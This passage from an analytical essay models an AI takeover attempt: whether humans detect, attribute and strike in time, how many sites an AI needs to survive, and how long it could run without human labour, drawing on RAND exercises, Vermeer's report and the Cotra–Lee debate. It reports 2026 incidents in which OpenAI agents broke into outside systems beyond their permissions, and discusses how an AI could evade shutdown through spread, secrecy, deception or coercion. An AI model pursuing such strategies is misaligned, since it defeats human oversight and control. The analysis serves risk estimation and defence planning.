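People have to detect that something is wrong, attribute it to an AI, authorise a response and then carry it out. The chain rule applies to these steps just as it does to the AI's. Suppose, with invented figures, that people detect the attempt in time with probability 0.9, and that, if each previous step succeeds, they attribute it correctly with probability 0.8 and authorise a strike with probability 0.7. The probability of a strike in time is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. If such a strike disables enough of the AI 60% of the time, people win in about 30% of cases and C is about 0.7, even though each step was more likely than not to succeed.

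The steps of a counterstrike can fail together. An AI that has subverted its monitoring software can hide its takeover attempt, and it may also be able to plant misleading evidence and interfere with the messages ordering a strike. An estimator who gives detection a low probability for this reason should usually lower the probabilities of the later steps too.

But the chain can also be too strict, because people can sometimes skip a step. For example, a technician can unplug a suspicious server without knowing what is running on it. The estimator should therefore ask which responses need attribution or a political decision, and how long those steps usually take.

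### Two delays from 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide some real dates. In both, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) broke into outside computers while working on tasks their developer, OpenAI, had given them, though neither incident was a takeover attempt.

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11–13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who reconstructed the timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. The next day it linked this activity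 to the breach, told Hugging Face and began containing the agents.

The other incident began on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent got past the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government's systems failed to detect it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing past tests. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox.

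| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in begins | 11 July | 18 June |
| The target's operator notices | by 13 July | not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI notices | 19 July | mid-August |
| OpenAI tells the operator | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from break-in to being told | 9 | 84 |

Nobody knew about the incident for most of the 84 days, but OpenAI had known for almost four weeks when it sent the email. The agency that runs the portal then took five days to report the incident to Australia's signals intelligence service, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting.

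The Hugging Face case also shows that an alarm can go off without the people in charge understanding what is happening. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents passing messages to one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July another alert led them to a serious compromise of an internal system, which they took offline, and similar tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of incident response didn't grasp the significance of the messages between agents at the time. If detection means that someone with the power to act understands what is happening, it came more than seven weeks after the team first saw the agents' behavior.

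Two cases can't establish a typical delay, and they could mislead in either direction. People eventually discovered both incidents, and an AI attempting a takeover would probably hide more carefully. But the stakes were also low. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that nobody's personal information was believed to have been exposed. A government would presumably respond faster to an email about an AI takeover.

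The dates support a range of days to months for attribution, which the estimator can compare with the AI's speed. If an AI's copies doubled every three days, an illustrative rate, one copy would become eight after nine days. After 84 days the same rate would give more than 250 million, so the AI would have run out of computers to copy itself to long before then. In some scenarios, humans might survive a nine-day delay but not an 84-day one.

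Hugging Face also shut the intruders out a week before it knew where they came from. Defenders can sometimes protect a target without identifying the attacker, but this leaves the attacker's own servers running.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has rehearsed how the US government might respond to a much worse attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", the first in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each run had 11 to 14 players, making 50 places in all. Current or former government principals filled seven places, government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

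In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

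The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so blaming the wrong culprit could waste time and also turn the countries whose help it most needs into opponents.

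Players in all four runs therefore asked for a faster way to trace attacks. They also proposed "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible and so would not have to wait for attribution. These were strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Carrying out the decisions also looked hard. Players doubted that the United States could quickly shut down large numbers of connected machines, because it would first need to know what was installed where and then get many companies, some of them foreign, to cooperate. In the second turn every group wanted to attack the AI, but none was sure how. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need to organise a response.

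Many players concluded that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. They cited how far the AI had spread, but the designers had written that spread into the scenario, so the players' conclusion is weak evidence for a high C. The exercise also involved no real machines, so it can't show whether a shutdown would have worked. It is better evidence about how officials think when they don't know who is attacking them, and it suggests that the estimator should assign a separate probability, well below 1, to the defenders identifying their attacker.

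### Switching off, cutting off and striking

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts the ways of disabling an AI into three classes by how much they harm everyone else. Each more harmful class requires a higher level of authority. The mildest measures affect at most a single data centre, and a developer can often take them alone. The middle class includes shutting down groups of data centres, cutting parts of the network and disabling robots. The most drastic measures shut down power and industry over wide areas, which could interrupt medical care and the supply of food and water for billions of people.

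According to the paper, there is probably a large jump between the mildest class and the next. An AI that one data centre can't contain has probably spread to many places, so a case where people need to close just two or three data centres is unlikely.

Humans can stop an AI that runs in many places if they know where it is running and can shut it down there. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres at once, as a Vox article points out, but their operators know which ones and can stop the models in all of them. Copies are harder to stop on machines whose owners don't know they are there, or in a country whose government is protecting the AI.

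Cutting a site's network connection prevents the copies of the AI there from spreading and coordinating, but leaves them running. Cutting its power stops them once any backup supply runs out, and affects the neighbours only if people have to black out a whole district. Military strikes can destroy the equipment permanently and could be effective against an AI that needs large server farms, but striking a data centre in another country without its consent is an attack on that country.

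A human counterstrike might well defeat an early takeover attempt. People don't have to find every copy of the AI at once if the copies they miss are cut off from repairs and spare parts.

### Vermeer's three last resorts

Some situations would call for a response that works worldwide. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and with global reach. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND who also co-wrote the report on the exercise, left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. He also left out military strikes on power or computing equipment because they looked too hard to carry out globally.

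One option for a counterstrike is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which comes from a nuclear explosion in space and can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Each explosion has strong effects over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres may weaken it more than most. Only an actual attempt would show how much equipment would fail.

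Vermeer finds that the pulse would be viable only if four conditions held. The equipment the AI relies on would have to fail, the United States would need enough suitable weapons, the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back, and other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. The last condition is demanding because the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. If, purely for illustration, each condition had a 50% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%. Vermeer gives no numbers but thinks meeting all four may be extremely unlikely, especially if the effect has to be global. Where people know which sites to disable, he expects other measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, to do less harm.

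Another option is to shut down the internet. The aim would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

- Disrupting the routing system that directs traffic between networks would require control over most of the companies that run the internet's backbone, many of them outside the United States.
- Disabling the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, looks more manageable. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of those have their headquarters in the United States. But many lookups would keep working for about a day from stored copies, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, since names exist for the convenience of people.
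- Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and around 600 undersea cables, including planned ones, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible in any useful time, although cutting the busiest connections could slow traffic a great deal.

All three would contain the AI without destroying it. People would then have to find and destroy it without the internet, while payments, public safety services and industrial control systems that rely on the internet failed.

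The remaining option is to use specialised AI against the rogue AI. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. These would do less damage to infrastructure than the other options, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work, but nobody has built them for this purpose. A hunter might also need as much independence as the AI it hunts, which would make it hard to control. However, people could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal whatever computing power it could find.

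Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide. This should raise C, but only in scenarios that match his assumptions. He assumes an AI that has spread or is about to spread around the world and can survive without human maintenance, which fits a late attempt after a hidden build-up. Applying his conclusion to an early breakout from one developer's servers would combine the C of one AI with the A of another. He also considers only what one country can do at short notice, which makes his outlook more pessimistic than it needs to be. He says that countries that had planned together beforehand could have better options.

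### The arithmetic of many sites

An AI can improve its chances of surviving a counterstrike by running in many places. Suppose it runs at 20 sites and a counterstrike disables each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 are disabled is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one survives 64% of the time. With 100 sites, the chance that at least one survives is 99.4%. To reduce that chance to 5%, people would have to disable each site with probability of about 0.9995.

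This calculation makes the AI look almost impossible to eliminate, and the assumption of independence does most of the work. The sites may share a weakness. They might run on hardware with the same built-in shut-off switch, for example, or the same hunting program might recognise every copy. Suppose there is one measure that disables every site with probability 0.3, and that if it fails, people go after the sites one by one as before. The chance that at least one site survives is then

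0.7 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) = 45% for 20 sites
0.7 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) = 70% for 100 sites

Adding more sites can't raise the AI's chance of survival above 70%, because extra copies don't protect against something that disables all of them. So a modest chance of finding a shared weakness can help people more than a small improvement in the success rate at each site.

A common cause can also help the AI. For example, if it learns of the planned strike, it may be able to move most of its copies beforehand.

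### Why one surviving site is not a continuing attempt

One surviving site is usually not enough for the AI to continue its attempt. The site may have too little hardware to run many copies, or to run a large model at a useful speed, and it may be cut off from the money, people and machines that the attempt relied on. People also now know what they are looking for. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* accepts that an AI may survive the containment stage, as long as it can't operate freely.

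The estimator therefore needs to specify how many sites the AI must keep to continue. If it has 100 sites and needs at least 10, and people disable each with probability 0.95 independently, it has a 2.8% chance of keeping enough. Including the shared weakness lowers this to 2%. The difference between 70% and 2% comes entirely from the number of sites the AI is assumed to need.

With a 0.5 probability that a strike comes in time, as in the earlier example, those figures give a C of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 85%, if one site is enough for the AI. If it needs ten sites, C is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 51%. In the second case, nearly all of the AI's chances come from the strike arriving late or not at all, so the estimator should spend more time on detection and authorisation than on how many server halls a missile can hit.

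A small change in assumptions can greatly alter a low estimate like this. A 5% chance that the AI learned of the plan and saved every site would raise the 2.8% to 7.7%.

One surviving site could still matter later. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates containment from "threat neutralisation", which means removing the AI before people restore the power and the networks. Otherwise, a dormant copy could start again, having learned from the failure. The surest remedy would be to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected indefinitely, but according to the paper, people probably wouldn't accept this after anything short of a near-extinction. It's simplest to count a restart as a new attempt with its own A and C, so that dormant survival doesn't inflate the first attempt's C. R covers whether a surviving group of sites could keep running without deliveries and repairs,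 and H covers whether it could withstand months of further attacks.

### What might stop people from striking

People might detect an attempt, identify the AI responsible and still not act. A simple model shows how the reasons interact. Let q be the probability, as leaders see it, that a takeover attempt is really under way. Let b be the harm that a strike would be expected to prevent if it is, t the harm to expect from retaliation, and k the harm that the strike does in any case. A strike is worth ordering if

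q × (b − t) > k

Suppose b is 40 and k is 10, in arbitrary units. If the AI can't threaten retaliation, leaders should strike once q exceeds 25%. If it can threaten retaliation with an expected harm of 20, q must exceed 50%. If the expected harm reaches 40, leaders shouldn't strike even if they are certain. This is the coercion scenario, in which C is high even if the AI has few sites, because nobody orders a strike.

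Real leaders won't calculate like this, but the model separates three things that would hold them back. The first is the harm the strike itself would do, k, which could be enormous for a general shutdown of power. The second is doubt, which lowers q and, as the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents suggest, could last for weeks. The third is retaliation, which might come from the AI or from other states that mistake the counterstrike for an attack on them.

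Doubt can also make people act more forcefully. In the RAND exercise, Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about further attacks made players favour more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even when it would be disruptive. Real officials might be more cautious, because a blackout in the game hurt nobody.

Preparation makes k smaller. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know society can get through it, and it prioritises food supplies, medicines and backup power. In the model, halving k from 10 to 5 lowers the required certainty from 25% to 12.5%, or from 50% to 25% if the AI is threatening retaliation. A country that can manage without its networks for a month can therefore act on weaker evidence. The argument is plausible but untested, and leaders may also hesitate for other reasons, such as fear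 of looking foolish if the alarm is false.

The two sides could also try to reach a settlement. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard theory of war, the bargaining model, to this case. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to a war. Suppose both agree that humans would win with probability 0.7, and that war would cost each side a tenth of everything at stake. Humans should accept any share above 0.6, and the AI any share above 0.2, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But if humans believe that they would win with probability 0.7 while the AI puts its own chances at 0.6, humans want at least 0.6 and the AI wants at least 0.5. No division satisfies both, and they fight. (The figures are illustrative.)

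Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and there is no earlier war to learn from. He also points out that an AI whose power keeps growing could demand better terms next year, so people have little reason to trust a promise it makes today, and those who foresee this have a reason to strike while they still can. Threats from a growing AI would therefore prevent an attack less reliably than nuclear deterrence between two stable powers. But Goldstein's analysis applies to AI systems about as powerful as humanity, and he mostly treats humanity as one party. Governments that can't agree may fail to strike even when a strike would be in their common interest.

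A takeover attempt can still succeed after a settlement. If people agree not to strike and the AI uses the time to gain power they can't take back, it has survived without facing a counterstrike, and the case counts toward C.

Visible preparations may also lower A, because an AI that expects a fast, well-rehearsed shutdown has less reason to attempt a takeover. Preparations lower C for any particular AI, but if they mostly deter AIs that would have failed anyway, the average C among the remaining attempts could fall much less, or even rise.

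## How long the AI could run without human labour and supplies

Copies of an AI that survive a counterstrike still run on machines that people power, cool and repair. R, the factor for supplies and labour, depends heavily on the AI's runway, which is how long it could run without human labour and supplies. These would continue in many scenarios, but an AI with a two-week runway would have to make sure they did, by deceiving, paying or forcing people to work for it. If its runway were twenty years, it would have time to find another solution.

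### What a data centre needs

Most advanced AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Data centres hold thousands of these chips and need at least five things to keep them running.

| Need | Who supplies it today |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Power-station operators, grid controllers, and the miners and pipeline crews who supply fuel |
| Cooling | Technicians who maintain pumps, fans and chillers, and often a water company |
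| Spare parts | Factories that make power supplies, cables and pumps, and the drivers who deliver them |
| Replacement chips | Chip factories ("fabs"), the firms that build their machines, and the miners and refiners who supply their materials |
| Repair work | Technicians in the building, and electricians and line crews outside it |

*When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails* gives a detailed estimate of how long a power grid would run with nobody at the controls. Una, who had spent many months in the control rooms of power plants, wrote it for The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column. Coal plants typically raise an alarm that needs an operator's response every one to three hours, and many would shut down automatically within 12 to 18 hours. Gas pipelines would probably keep their pressure for one to three days. A nuclear plant might run for a few days to a week,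 and a hydroelectric plant for days or weeks.

The grid would fail sooner than its best plants, because each plant that shuts down disturbs the network and can force others to shut down. Una guesses that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours, and that few sites would still have power after a week. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also gives fossil-fuel plants 24 hours at most. These are informal estimates, and Una's assumes that coal supplies about half of US electricity, which is no longer true. The gas plants that have replaced much of the coal wouldn't last much longer on Una's figures.

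An AI might keep the grid running for longer than an empty control room would. Una also considers operators who have some warning and can split the grid into separate islands, cut off customers and disable minor alarms. Fuel then becomes the limit. Coal plants have perhaps 45 to 60 days' supply, which could last six months or more at reduced output, and nuclear plants could run for a year or more before refuelling. An AI that controlled the grid's software could do much of the operators' work, but it would still need machines to push coal onto a conveyor or mend a fallen line. Grid power could therefore last from a day to about a year, depending on what the AI controls and which plants supply it.

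Backup generators would add little running time. According to National Geographic, most diesel generators would stop within a day or two if nobody refilled and maintained them. A local network with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls might run for days, weeks or possibly years.

### How long chips last

Chips should outlast the grid by a wide margin, though published failure rates are hard to interpret. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes, or about 0.18 failures per chip per year. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 56.6 hours between failures, at best, for 3,000 GPUs, or about 0.05 failures per chip per year. It also describes a training run on 992 chips at Meta that had to restart about every 14 hours, or about 0.63 restarts per chip per year.

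The highest of these rates is twelve times the lowest, and all of them include faults other than permanent chip failures. A single fault can interrupt a training run that uses thousands of chips, and a restart may be enough to fix it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analyzes two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, an American supercomputer. Cui projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures, most of which would be unnecessary if each GPU were available 99.9% of the time. This estimate also covers interruptions, so it is a poor guide to how many chips would still work after ten years without repairs.

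Suppose, for illustration, that an AI permanently loses chips at a continuous rate of 15% a year, and that a tenth of its original chips are enough to keep it going. If λ is the loss rate and f the fraction it needs, the chips last for

T = ln(1/f) / λ = ln(10) / 0.15 ≈ 15 years

The fraction has to refer to the chips the AI has left after the counterstrike. If people destroy half of them, the AI needs a fifth of the remainder and can run for about 11 years instead of 15. If they destroy nine-tenths, it has no spare chips.

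The formula also assumes that old chips fail no faster than new ones. The research group AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. If most chips wore out around that age, the 15-year estimate would be far too high. But an AI that expected no deliveries could run only the tenth of its chips that it needed and leave the rest switched off. It would then lose 1.5% of its original stock a year instead of 15%, and its spare chips would last 60 years if they didn't deteriorate in storage.

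### The input that runs out first

The runway is the shortest of these times, because the AI needs every input at once:

runway = min(T for power, T for cooling, T for spare parts, T for chips, T for repairs)

If the grid runs for two weeks without human labour, which is generous by Una's estimate, and the chips last 15 years, the AI could run for only two weeks unless its site has its own power. More durable chips wouldn't extend those two weeks.

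If the site has its own power, something else limits how long the AI can run, and it may be something cheap. Suppose the cooling pumps last two years without maintenance. The AI could then run for two years, no matter how many chips still work. A robot that can fit new pumps would extend that time until the spares run out. Network switches seem less likely to be the limit. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that 0.051% of one common type of switch at the Chinese company Alibaba suffered a serious error or crash each month, or about 0.6% a year.

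The estimator has to compare each of these times with the time the AI needs to build a replacement. In the example, the AI has to replace the grid within two weeks, the pumps within two years and the chips within 15 years. If any replacement is late, the attempt fails, even if the others are ahead of schedule.

Estimates of the building time differ widely. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* guesses that an AI in control of a country could build an industry that runs without people in about a year. It names chip fabs as the main difficulty but gives no calculation. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the existing fabs, even with the machines and textbooks still there. A two-year runway is ample if building takes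 a year, but even the 15 years of chips aren't enough if it takes 30.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has suggested that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts responds that in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too. Nobody would run the power stations, make spare parts, or replace the GPUs. Much of the knowledge behind chipmaking exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

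An AI might work out for itself how to run the industries it depends on, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of success without practice. Even robots with perfect hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still can't make a chip. The AI could practise first, but people would notice it running its own chip factory or power grid much more easily than they would discover that it was lying about its aims.

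AI Impacts also argues that an AI with long-term goals would care about its own survival, because it has to be around to pursue them. An AI without such goals might not care, but it would also have less reason to seek power. AI Impacts concedes that an AI could still kill humans at the cost of its own survival, as in a human murder-suicide.

One reader fairly objected that the essay never tries to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The AI has options between killing everyone today and waiting until it can run the whole economy without them. For example, it could stockpile parts, or leave alive the people whose work it needs.

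The argument lowers both R and A for an attempt that kills everyone early. It lowers A because an AI that can plan should foresee the problem. It does much less to lower the probability of a takeover that leaves people alive. If an AI killed everyone and then stopped running two weeks later, that would be human extinction but not a takeover as defined here.

### Byrnes's solar panel

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the AI would fail if everyone died. He imagines an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip, with one solar panel and two robots that it steers remotely. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it. Each extra chip and panel the robots salvage can run another copy of the AI, and homes and data centres hold enough chips for a very large number of copies. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and Byrnes thinks that GPUs can last for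 decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. He points out that students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control.

Byrnes accepts that the AI would need a long time to make its own chips, but thinks it could use a far simpler supply chain than ours. Human industry has spent decades reducing the cost of each chip rather than simplifying production. The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever built. An electron-beam machine is much simpler and can draw even finer patterns, but it is very slow. No company would fill square kilometres of warehouse with millions of these machines, but an AI with no competitors and plenty of time might make chips this way.

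A critic answered that without people, power stations would break down within weeks or months and the grid would collapse within days, and that an AI with no electricity couldn't build anything. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for this reason. Home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but he thinks a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and common parts. The critic conceded that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

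Byrnes assumes an AI that fits on one chip, while the critic expects the first AI capable of such feats to need far more computing power. A modern data-centre chip draws about 700 watts and a rooftop solar panel averages about 70 watts over day and night, so one chip needs about ten panels and a battery, which two robots could plausibly assemble. A 100-megawatt data centre would need about 1.4 million panels. Byrnes's argument is therefore strong only if the AI is small, so an estimator who finds it persuasive should ask how small a capable AI could be at the time of the attempt.

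The robots are also a weak point. Maintaining another robot's motors for years is much harder than making coffee under remote control, and with only two robots, a few accidents in one week could end the project. Having more robots would make the AI less vulnerable to accidents, but would also require more maintenance.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests what AI models can do, has proposed a milestone that makes this dispute easier to forecast. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, power stations and robots, as well as its software.

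The AI would first have to maintain and eventually replace its equipment. It could grow for a while by making its programs more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but further growth would require mines, silicon wafers, new chips and new power sources. In the long run, Cotra adds, it would have to cope with scarce materials, pollution from its own industry and perhaps geomagnetic storms.

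Whether an AI population is self-sufficient depends on how widely people have deployed AI as well as on what it can do. If AI systems could operate power plants through robots but people still did the work, the AI population wouldn't be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this gap between ability and use will be short, because companies will race to automate their own production. In January 2026 she considered self-sufficient AI plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

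In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated this forecast. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never arriving. His median is 50 years. He has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, and has learned to expect anything physical to take longer than it seems it should. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose robots delivered lunch on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

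### Robots

Lee and Cotra disagree about what most limits humanoid robots. Lee points to their bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply enough force to pick up an object without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Human bodies also work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Cotra thinks the larger problem is their ability to perceive and plan, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make robots with today's bodies much more useful.

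Today's robots are far from replacing human labour, though this doesn't settle the argument. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year. It expects about 806,000 installations in 2029. These machines mostly do fixed tasks in places that people have set up for them.

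Humanoids are much rarer. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size ones in 2025, and most current uses are specialised and often require a person to steer the robot remotely, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that many buyers wanted data for training AI models, not productive work. It also cites a Bank of America forecast that companies will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

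Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people. If the number were 30 million and a humanoid robot could replace each person, the AI would need 30 million robots. In 2025, 7,000 were sold. If sales doubled every year and the robots never wore out, there would be 30 million of them in about 2037. Lee raises the case in which each robot lasts only a week. Keeping 30 million at work would then require more than 1.5 billion new robots a year, which production would reach in about 2043 if it doubled at the same rate.

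The estimate of six extra years assumes that people are still helping to build the robots. Without people, the robots would have to build and repair one another, and a robot that breaks after a week has only that week to help build its replacement. Lee's concern about durability is therefore a stronger argument against robots being self-sufficient than against there being many of them.

Cotra also sees a possible route without humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research until it had tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find something eventually, but thinks it might need decades to develop a new kind of technology.

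### Tacit knowledge and incentives

Skills that nobody has written down are another obstacle. Lee describes thousands of workers in Taiwan who each know something specific, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. Cotra offers two answers. Companies may train AI on these tasks because automating them would be profitable. Or AI systems may become so good at learning that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through trial and error.

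Her second answer requires time, which an AI that can't run for long without human labour and supplies doesn't have. Experiments in a fab use up machines and materials, and an AI that has lost its human suppliers can't simply order more. Her first answer is stronger, because the learning would happen while people were still paying for it, before the takeover attempt.

Whether companies will pay to automate chip fabs is also in dispute. Clara Collier, who interviewed Lee and Cotra, suggested that an automated fab would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't sure that workers are what limits a fab's output, and he assumed that companies had already automated most of the routine tasks, though he said he didn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view. Cotra answered that anything that helps companies build and staff new fabs would be valuable, because demand for AI chips is growing faster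 than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, is adding capacity.

Collier then asked about the thousands of less profitable activities further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these at once, much as AI models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time from very broad training. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because paying someone to carry parts to a fixed robot is cheaper than building one that walks.

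Lee's point about the last few per cent is the best reason to doubt a ten-year forecast, because AI isn't self-sufficient while people still do the last 1% of the work, whereas an ordinary company can leave that work to them forever. But an AI that can do nearly everything else may need only a few people, and the question would then be whether it can get them to do the remaining work, rather than whether machines can do it.

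### Adequacy and the industrial seed

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a lower milestone, "adequacy", which can apply to any sector of the economy. A sector reaches adequacy when it would still produce something if all the humans were removed. Farming hasn't reached it, because tractors and harvesters would stop without people, however much they add to the harvest. Two later milestones are "parity", when removing the AI would slow a sector more than removing the people, and "supremacy", when removing the people would speed it up.

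Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, and that people may not notice when it gets there because they won't hand research over to AI systems that can barely do it. AI production, which includes the fabs and power plants, matters more for how long AI could run without people. She expects production to reach adequacy later, once AI systems have learned the physical skills and companies have built enough machines for them to operate.

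An industry that produces something without people may still produce too little to survive. Suppose machines can make new chips at a continuous rate of 12% of the remaining stock a year while the AI loses 15%. The stock then shrinks by 3% a year, and in the earlier formula the chips last

ln(10) / (0.15 − 0.12) ≈ 77 years

instead of 15. An industry too weak to sustain itself can therefore give the AI decades in which to improve it, provided that every other input lasts as long. Once production matches losses, the runway no longer has an end.

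In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman describes the smallest industry that could keep running without human labour and supplies. It is a remote facility with enough equipment "to build the tools to build the tools". This "seed" could consist of flexible machines, like a future version of 3D printers, and wouldn't have to match today's specialised supply chains. As long as it made more parts than it lost to decay, it could slowly rebuild an entire industrial civilisation.

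Shulman calls this "a very extreme technological demand", and nobody has built anything like it. If an AI had such seeds, the threat of mutual destruction would deter it much less. Training constantly creates and deletes copies of AI systems, so Shulman thinks their goals may not include the survival of any particular copy. An AI with a few well-protected seeds could therefore accept the loss of everything else. The seed would also make C and R rise together, because a hidden site that survives a counterstrike would no longer need deliveries that might reveal its location.

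### Why early attempts suffer most

If the AI in a late attempt controls the machines that run industry, its runway may be unlimited, and R is limited mainly by damage from the counterstrike. In an early attempt the AI doesn't control those machines, so people could defeat it by not turning up for work, even if they never found any of its hidden copies. Deliberate power cuts count as part of the counterstrike.

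An AI could avoid running out of human labour and supplies by keeping people at work. Deception would be the easiest way, because people would carry on as before, as they do in a hidden build-up. For example, a miner in Chile wouldn't need to be persuaded to serve an AI if the mine still sold to the same customers as last year.

In replies to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argues that people would notice a separate secret build-up. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. To build an army, it would need permits for large factories from officials who want to meet the chief executive, and thousands of skilled workers, some of whom would become suspicious. Building on a remote island would first require ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract attention. His objection is convincing for an AI that has to build everything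 in secret, but it applies much less to a hidden build-up in which governments and companies openly order the factories for their own purposes.

An AI that had stopped hiding could still coerce people to work for it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure* argues that an AI needs independent industry to rule a world without people, but not to rule people it has enslaved. Cotra likewise thinks an AI might keep robust control of the world while people still did important physical work.

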